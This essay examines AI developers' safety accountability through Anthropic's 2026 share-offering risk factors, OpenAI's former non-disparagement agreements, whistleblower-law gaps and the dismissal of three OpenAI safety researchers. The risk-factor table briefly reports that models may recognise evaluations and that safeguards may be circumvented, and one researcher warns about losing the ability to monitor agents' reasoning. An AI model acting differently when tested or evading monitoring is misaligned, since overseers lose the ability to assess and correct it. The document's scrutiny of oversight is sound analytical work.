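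Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, puts its safety mission on the cover and then spends more than 90 pages on risks. Many of the warnings concern the very things its safety commitments depend on:

| Subject | What Anthropic tells investors |
|---|---|
| Mission | It can't assure them that it will achieve its stated purpose |
| Testing | Models may recognise evaluations, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety |
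| Alignment | Its ability to measure whether models share its intended goals may decline |
| Release decisions | They involve judgement, and it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict |
| Safeguards | People may get around them, or someone may switch them off by accident |
| Pace | AI may advance faster than it can evaluate and safeguard new models |

The warning about testing appeared in a September draft that Reuters reviewed (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The other warnings come from accounts of the October filing in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

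These warnings are somewhat more informative than a press release because Anthropic could face lawsuits for leaving out something important. But they aren't calibrated estimates, because lawyers list risks to protect the company if things go wrong and have little reason to say how likely each one is. Anthropic told investors that its safety work was resource-intensive, with uncertain returns, but Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for its spending on that work. Earlier that month, the company had said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

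thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He also notes which of Dario Amodei's September proposals the company commits to by itself. It will accept embedded evaluators, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Here the filing is more useful than the essay, since investors would have good reason to complain if Anthropic had hidden a plan to stop training on its own.

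According to the filing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, but a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders will have very little influence over whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, so their main options are to sell their shares or sue.

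Securities law may have affected at least one safety disclosure. Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for faster AI research, and in November it changed the warning to say that it had met the threshold. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, and Anthropic's lawyers would have known this. METR's report, published a few days before the change, may well have been the more important cause, but the law made it riskier to keep the old wording.

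OpenAI's equivalent document is still secret. The company filed a confidential draft on 22 May 2026, and Sam Altman has since ruled out a public offering that year, citing safety concerns, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. OpenAI doesn't have to publish its risk factors until at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. It did give private investors a similar document during its record funding round. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* describes risks from that document involving dependence on Microsoft, chip supplies and lawsuits, but doesn't mention safety commitments.

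Even a candid prospectus protects only people who buy shares. The State of AI, a commentary site, observes that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money. If a developer skipped a biology test and the share price didn't move, investors would have no loss to recover, even if the company had put everyone else in great danger.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can often see a breach long before a regulator can, and they can reveal breaches that no published document would. Former staff exposed how little computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received, and an employee told a board member about the missed safety review in India.

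Other employees have left with more general warnings. *OpenAI firings* (Geo News, 2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. The same month, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. These are informed opinions worth taking seriously, but they don't establish that either company broke a particular promise. Investigators would have more to check if an employee made a specific claim, such as that a test didn't happen on a certain date.

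Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for knowing what was in them. OpenAI released former employees from the promise the day after Vox published the documents. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities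 and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

Because of the ban on mentioning the agreement, an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might have concluded that most were satisfied, without knowing that some stood to lose a lot of money by speaking out.

### Gaps in whistleblower protection

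In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. An employee who revealed that a company had abandoned a voluntary safety test might have had no legal protection, because abandoning it was legal.

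SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report that they reasonably believe the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

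Other workers have less protection. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of the framework can rely on California's general whistleblower law, because the breach is now illegal. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be covered. SB 53's special protection doesn't extend to contractors. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

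Federal securities law protects people who report possible violations to the SEC, which can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. When a company sells shares to the public, its employees gain further protection for reporting shareholder fraud internally. The share offering could therefore give a safety researcher at Anthropic some legal protection, but only if the safety problem also involved misleading investors.

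A small drop in each employee's willingness to report a breach can make exposure much less likely, so a company doesn't have to silence everyone. Suppose 20 people know about a breach and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of a report falls to 33 per cent. If only three people know, the same change reduces it from 14 per cent to 6 per cent.

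### The dismissals at OpenAI

This is why three dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 attracted so much attention. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment (making models follow human intentions). Geo News reported that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". At least two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

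The three gave their own accounts on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody had told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for months of warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

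Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any and called the firing "pretextual". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang said other employees had also left under suspicious circumstances, and that colleagues would now conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

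They also published a letter urging OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let internal and external researchers talk openly.

OpenAI replied the next day with a much longer statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It gave no details of the breach because, it said, it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

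Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still give it something without permission, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. But it has asked the public to accept an accusation of serious misconduct without showing any evidence. The employees say it hasn't shown them the evidence either, though they also have an obvious interest in the matter.

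METR took part in many of the conversations, so it presumably knows much of what Korbak told it, though not necessarily what OpenAI had authorised him to say. A court could examine the messages together with OpenAI's policies. SB 53 might help the three if OpenAI dismissed them for warning managers about catastrophic danger. It would probably help much less if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told METR, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

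The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, and METR is now one of its embedded assessors. But under the terms for Apollo, an unapproved employee who wants to report a problem has to expect OpenAI to join the conversation. OpenAI announced that arrangement six weeks after it dismissed three employees in a dispute over contact with outsiders.
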